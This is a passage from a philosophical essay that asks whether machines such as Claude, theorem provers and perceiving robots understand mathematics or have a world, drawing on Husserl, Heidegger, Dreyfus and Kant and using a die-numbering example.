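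All this is good evidence that Claude grasps connections between mathematical ideas, in whatever sense its successes require. If a pupil found new theorems and explained them, nobody would doubt that the pupil understood them. A follower of Husserl could answer that we trust this test with pupils because we already know that matches and other countable things appear to them. Without that knowledge, the same performance might come from skilful work with surrogates. This answer is consistent, but it means no mathematical achievement could show that a machine understood mathematics.

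### Four possibilities

Having a world and understanding one can combine in four ways.

| Possibility | Examples | Why they belong there |
|---|---|---|
| Both | An adult human | Sees the die as solid, and can explain or check why the far face is a five |
| A world without understanding | An infant or an animal; a perceiving robot, if Mensch is right | Lasting things appear to it, but it can't justify what it takes to be so |
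| Understanding without a world | A theorem prover, if supplying grounds is enough | Justifies its results, although no things appear to it |
| Neither | Husserl's calculating machine; a theorem prover, if understanding needs fulfilment; a perceiving robot, if Dreyfus is right | Gets results without insight, and nothing appears or matters to it |

"Theorem prover" here means a system that both finds and checks proofs. The adult is the only uncontroversial case of both achievements, though even adults understand much less than they experience. For infants, 楊 relies on how perception works before anyone uses concepts. A child who knows one cat can recognise others of different sizes and colours, and even a cartoon cat. A child learning to walk or throw a ball also deals with gravity without knowing any law of it. Heidegger would not have put animals in the same row, since he thought that they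 do not meet things *as* the things they are. They belong there on the lower standard, which requires only that things be significant for the animal.

The dispute about the robot is over whether anything appears to it and whether it must have needs for things to matter to it. The dispute about the theorem prover is over whether a series of correct steps amounts to understanding when nobody has the subject matter itself in view. If engineers combined the two machines, the result could describe a die, predict its far side and prove theorems about it. Both disputes would remain, because neither machine's abilities help answer the question about the other.

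### Whether understanding needs a world first

Husserl argues that the world comes first because judgements get their sense from experience. People who had never perceived anything could learn that "salty" often goes with "sea" and seldom with "sky", but they would not know what sort of mistake it is to call the sky salty. Arithmetic may also depend on things that last. Five matches and two matches make seven because none of them vanishes or merges with another while we count. Raindrops on a window do merge, so five and two more may end up as one. People don't conclude from this that arithmetic is wrong, because they can tell when things have stayed separate. A being for which nothing lasted could not confirm the sum with matches or anything else.

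Mathematics, however, goes far beyond what people perceive. Nobody has perceived all the prime numbers, and Lopes emphasises Husserl's remark that mathematicians move their piles of thought about "with the most sovereign freedom". Lopes takes this freedom to show that symbolic thinking is not tied to the body's surroundings. It does show that people need not return to perception at every step. But Husserl also held that surrogates stand in for something, so they may still have first got their sense from experience.

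People may need perception to acquire the concept of number, but it doesn't follow that every possible thinker does. Children often learn to count on their fingers, yet a being without fingers could count. Understanding a subject doesn't require perceiving it either, since a person who has been blind from birth can understand optics. However, this person can connect what they learn about light with a world of touch, sound and movement, so the example doesn't show that someone could understand optics without having any world at all.

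The claim is therefore more convincing for things such as dice than for pure mathematics. If opposite faces must add up to seven, there are exactly two ways to number a die. With the one on top and the two in front, the three is on the right in one arrangement and on the left in the other. A theorem prover could establish this even if no die had ever appeared to it. But the two arrangements are mirror images, so a description of which faces are opposite or next to each other fits both and can't determine which die is on the table. Kant thought that left and right hands, which are also mirror images, show that people grasp some differences between objects only through perception. A prover with a camera could tell the two dice apart because its picture has a left and a right side, whether or not the die appeared to it as a solid thing.
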